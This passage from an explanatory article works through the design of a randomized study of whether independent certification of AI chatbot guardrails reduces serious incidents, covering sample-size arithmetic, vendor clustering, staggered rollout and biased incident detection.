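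The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. According to Mumtaz and colleagues, it requires reports of deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. However, this applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk, so a shop's refund chatbot would probably be exempt.

### Designing the missing study

A study of certification would follow two groups of deployments for a year. In one group, the vendor would vouch for its own guardrail as usual. In the other, an outside body would also test and certify it. The researchers would compare the share of deployments in each group that had at least one serious incident.

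The study would have to be large because serious incidents are uncommon. Nobody knows the true rate, but assume that 4% of deployments have an incident each year and that outside certification cuts this to 2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's *power*), and at most a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. The number of deployments needed in each group is then

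(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the squared difference between the rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of deployments needed. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power. With 1,140 deployments in each group, the study would be expected to have about 46 incidents without certification and 23 with it. Detecting the same proportional reduction in rarer incidents would require far more deployments.

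| Yearly incident rate, without and with certification | Deployments needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 4% and 3% | about 5,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | about 11,700 |

These figures treat each deployment as independent, but one fault can affect all of a vendor's customers, as happened with Copilot. The study therefore needs many vendors as well as many deployments. If each vendor contributed 20 deployments and their outcomes had a modest correlation of 0.05, the required number of deployments would rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group would then need about 2,220 deployments from 112 vendors, so the 200 vendors in the Gujarat-style trial suggested earlier would be slightly too few.

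The vendors that go first should be chosen at random. This avoids the selection problem in the Cyber Essentials figures, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

Many vendors might refuse to join a study that could leave them without a certificate. To address this, the researchers could stagger adoption by randomly dividing the vendors into four waves and certifying one wave every three months, so that every vendor had a certificate within a year. Each quarter, they would compare certified vendors with those still waiting. If a new kind of attack appeared, it would affect both groups, so the comparison would remain fair. In a simple before-and-after study, researchers could easily attribute a rise in incidents to the certificate when the new attack caused it, or credit the certificate with a fall that would have happened anyway. However,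 the staggered comparison would end when the last wave was certified, so the researchers could miss benefits that take longer to appear.

The hardest problem is counting the incidents. Certification might require vendors to monitor their products more closely and so find incidents that others overlook. In the example of 46 incidents against 23, suppose that uncertified vendors and their customers notice a quarter of theirs, while certified ones notice 80%. The study would then record about 11 incidents without certification and 18 with it, so the certified products would appear to have about 60% more incidents when they actually had half as many.

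Poor detection weakens the study even if it is equally poor in both groups. If both groups noticed only a quarter of their incidents, the recorded rates would be 1% and 0.5%, and the study would need four times as many deployments.

To avoid this, one outside team should look for incidents in both groups in the same way, without relying on what vendors or buyers choose to report. The team could read complaints and refund records, check security logs, and plant harmless test items like Redmond's Project Bunny email. The people who decide whether an event is serious should not know which group it came from. They should also record false alarms, in case the certified guardrails simply block more.

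Researchers could test more cheaply whether guardrails themselves reduce incidents, because they could randomize individual deployments instead of whole vendors. Half of the buyers could run the guardrail in blocking mode and half in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This would be acceptable only for low-risk uses, such as answering a shop's product questions, since the second group would have less protection. A vendor as large as AWS or Microsoft could probably find 2,280 willing customers by itself. Because the vendor would have an interest in the outcome, someone else should hold the data and publish the plan before any results come in.
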